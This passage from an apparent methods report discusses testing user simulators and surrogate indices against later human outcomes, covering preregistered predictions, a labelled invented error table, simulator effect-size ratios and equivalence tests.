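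*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports a more demanding test, also at Netflix. When the index showed a significant benefit, the two-month data confirmed it in 79% of cases. But the index detected only 65% of the changes that the two-month data supported. These tests cover only two months of customer behavior, and there is less evidence about harmful changes because companies often end an experiment early if it goes badly. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing substitutes for a well-run long experiment, partly because researchers need some long experiments to check whether a surrogate works.

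### Testing a simulator against later human data

A simulator is also a way of predicting later outcomes from early ones, so researchers can test it in a similar way. They would need human results from several dates and a simulator that includes the passage of time. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the simulator to the human ratings from before the conversation, right after it and one month later. This sets values such as the rate of forgetting.
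2. Freeze the simulator, including the version of the language model, and publicly register its predictions for months 3 and 10.
3. Collect the human ratings at those dates and measure the simulator's errors.
4. Compare these errors with those of simpler predictions made from the same early data.

To illustrate the third and fourth steps, suppose the persuasive AI's effect on people was 12 points at first and 6 after one month, and later proves to be 4 and 2 points.

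| Prediction | Month 3 | Month 10 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change after month 1 | 6 | 6 | 3.0 |
| The effect halves every month | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Simulator | 5 | 3 | 1.0 |

In this invented case, the simulator predicted more accurately than the one-line decay curve. If its average error had been 2.5 points, the curve would have been more accurate, however lifelike the simulated conversations were.

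Registering the predictions before the later surveys also ensures that the language model hasn't already seen the results. A model tested on an old experiment may have read the published results during training.

The researchers should predict the ratings of the neutral and no-AI groups too, because a simulator could predict the difference between groups correctly even if its ratings for both are wrong. They can also test predictions about individuals. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) proposes building a persona from the first part of a person's record, using it to predict what the person does later, and comparing that prediction with ones made using no persona or another person's persona. Using only the early part of the record also avoids the front-loading described above.

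Simulators can differ widely in the size of the effect they predict. In *USERARENA*, Zhao and colleagues tested eight simulators on the same two shopping recommendation policies and divided each simulated effect on clicks by the effect in a live experiment. A perfect simulator would score 1. All eight got the direction right, but their scores ranged from 0.004 to 2.15, and the closest to 1 was 0.71. For effects that have almost disappeared after ten months, it is safer to report errors in points than as ratios, because dividing by a number close to zero can make a tiny error look huge.

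Running more simulated users doesn't solve this. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), which describes simulations for twelve industry studies, notes that its intervals measure variation within the simulation, not the gap between simulated and real users. *Wrong Together* (2026) points out that different simulators may share the same error, so agreement between them isn't reliable evidence either. It uses an equivalence test, in which researchers choose the largest error they can accept and check whether the data rule out anything larger. If the acceptable error is one point, the human results must be precise enough to detect a one-point error, which again requires the large samples calculated above.

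*Wrong Together* also cites a warning that a simulator's success on past studies doesn't guarantee that it will work on new ones. The cycling study could test this by fitting the simulator only to the groups that had one or five sessions and having it predict the results after twenty. A harder and more useful test would be to fit the simulator to results from one AI system and predict the lasting effects of another, since developers want to use simulated users on assistants that nobody has tried yet.
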